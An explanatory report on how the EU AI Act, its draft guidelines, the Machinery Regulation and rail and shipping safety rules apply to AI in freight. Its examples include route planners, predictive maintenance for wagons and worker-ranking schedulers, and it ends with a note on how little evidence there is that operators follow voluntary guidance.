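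One of the sensitive uses is as a safety component of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) limit this category in transport to road traffic. It covers only systems for road authorities and traffic-system operators that a national government has designated as critical, which excludes ordinary hauliers.

Oddly, this means that a haulier's route planner that sends a heavy truck over a weak bridge most likely does not count as high-risk, even though a designated road authority's system for detecting heavy objects on the same bridge does.

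The draft is also unclear about predictive maintenance. It counts detecting worn parts as a safety function if neglecting the repair could directly cause physical harm. But it gives predictive maintenance "as part of a range of safety measures" as an example that is not high-risk, because other safeguards remain. The two passages are consistent if those safeguards would catch a failure the model misses. In the wagon example, they would if the model is used in addition to inspections, but not if it replaces them. An operator could make that switch years after buying the model, without changing its code.

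The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) acknowledges that these guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. The drafts also predate the July amendment, which narrowed the definition of a safety component. A tool intended only to improve performance now clearly has no safety function, but it can still qualify as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property.

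For regulated products, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) counts missed detections, false alarms and drift as malfunctions. Its examples of safety components include AI in a train that monitors speed limits and prevents collisions and derailments. But the AI Act places trains, motor vehicles and marine equipment in a separate group, to which few of its articles apply directly. The Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future rules for those products. The Act's direct duties would therefore probably not apply to the wagon-bearing model, even after August 2028.

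Software that manages workers is treated differently. The AI Act Service Desk's *Employment*, a page of official examples, classes a logistics scheduler as high-risk if it ranks workers by punctuality or refused shifts and gives the best shifts to those at the top. Software that only tracks parcels is not high-risk. A model that estimates delivery times without rating couriers may not be either, although critics blame such estimates for speeding by delivery riders in China.

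A supplier that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin can keep selling that system without meeting them, as long as its design does not change significantly. A supplier that retrains its model every month may have trouble saying when a significant change has occurred.

### Machinery, rail and shipping

Warehouse robots come under the EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to design in "protection against corruption", and its higher-risk category includes safety systems with "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*. It is debatable whether that phrase covers a model that stops learning before the robot leaves the factory.

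The July amendment also took machinery out of the AI Act's direct high-risk regime. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* cautions that the effect will depend on what those requirements contain. In January 2026, industry groups asked for a delay to the cybersecurity provisions in CECIMO's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026). These duties fall mainly on robot manufacturers, so they would do little about the picking rates warehouses set.

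Rail and shipping have older rules that require risk assessment whether or not a system uses AI. A 2013 EU regulation requires a railway that plans a change affecting safety to decide whether the change is significant. The criteria include how novel the change is, what would happen if it failed and how easily the railway could monitor or reverse it. Replacing bearing inspections with a model's predictions would very likely count as significant. For a significant change, the railway must identify the hazards and show how it will control them, and an independent body reviews the work. In the United States, the largest freight railroads must run risk reduction programmes that identify and address hazards.

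The International Safety Management Code requires shipping companies to assess the risks they identify to ships, crews and the environment, and to set up safeguards. Since 2021, regulators have also expected companies to include cyber risks. But a legal duty to assess risk does not ensure that companies assess the right risks. El Faro's owners were subject to the code, yet they did not train the captain effectively in his weather program.

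The table shows where common freight uses seem to fall in the EU, based partly on the draft guidelines.

| Use | Main rules |
|---|---|
| Haulier's route planner | General road and working-time law, but usually no high-risk duties |
| Model that predicts truck failures | Vehicle inspection and safety law |
| Model that predicts wagon failures | Rail risk assessment |
| Ship's voyage planner | International Safety Management Code |
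| Robot that uses a learned model to avoid people | Machinery Regulation from January 2027, with AI requirements due by August 2028 |
| Scheduler that ranks workers by behaviour | AI Act from December 2027 |

Route planning has the weakest protection before use. The law punishes drivers who break a weight limit or work too long, but nobody has to show beforehand that the route planner accounts for these limits.

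### Do operators follow the guidance?

The guidance is voluntary and has no reporting process, so it produces no figures on compliance. The agencies thank BP and several technology and security companies for contributing, but name no freight company.

The indirect evidence from freight is not encouraging. In the small 2026 survey of US private fleets, nearly two-thirds struggled with inaccurate data, one of the first risks the agencies list. The survey does not show how many had read the guidance, or whether those fleets relied on the data for safety. Railroads tightened their bearing alarms without a federal mandate, but only after the East Palestine derailment put them under heavy political pressure.

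An insurer or a large customer could ask an operator for three records: the trial results, including missed failures; the limit that triggers the fallback; and the date staff last practised working without the model. An operator that has followed the guidance should have all three.
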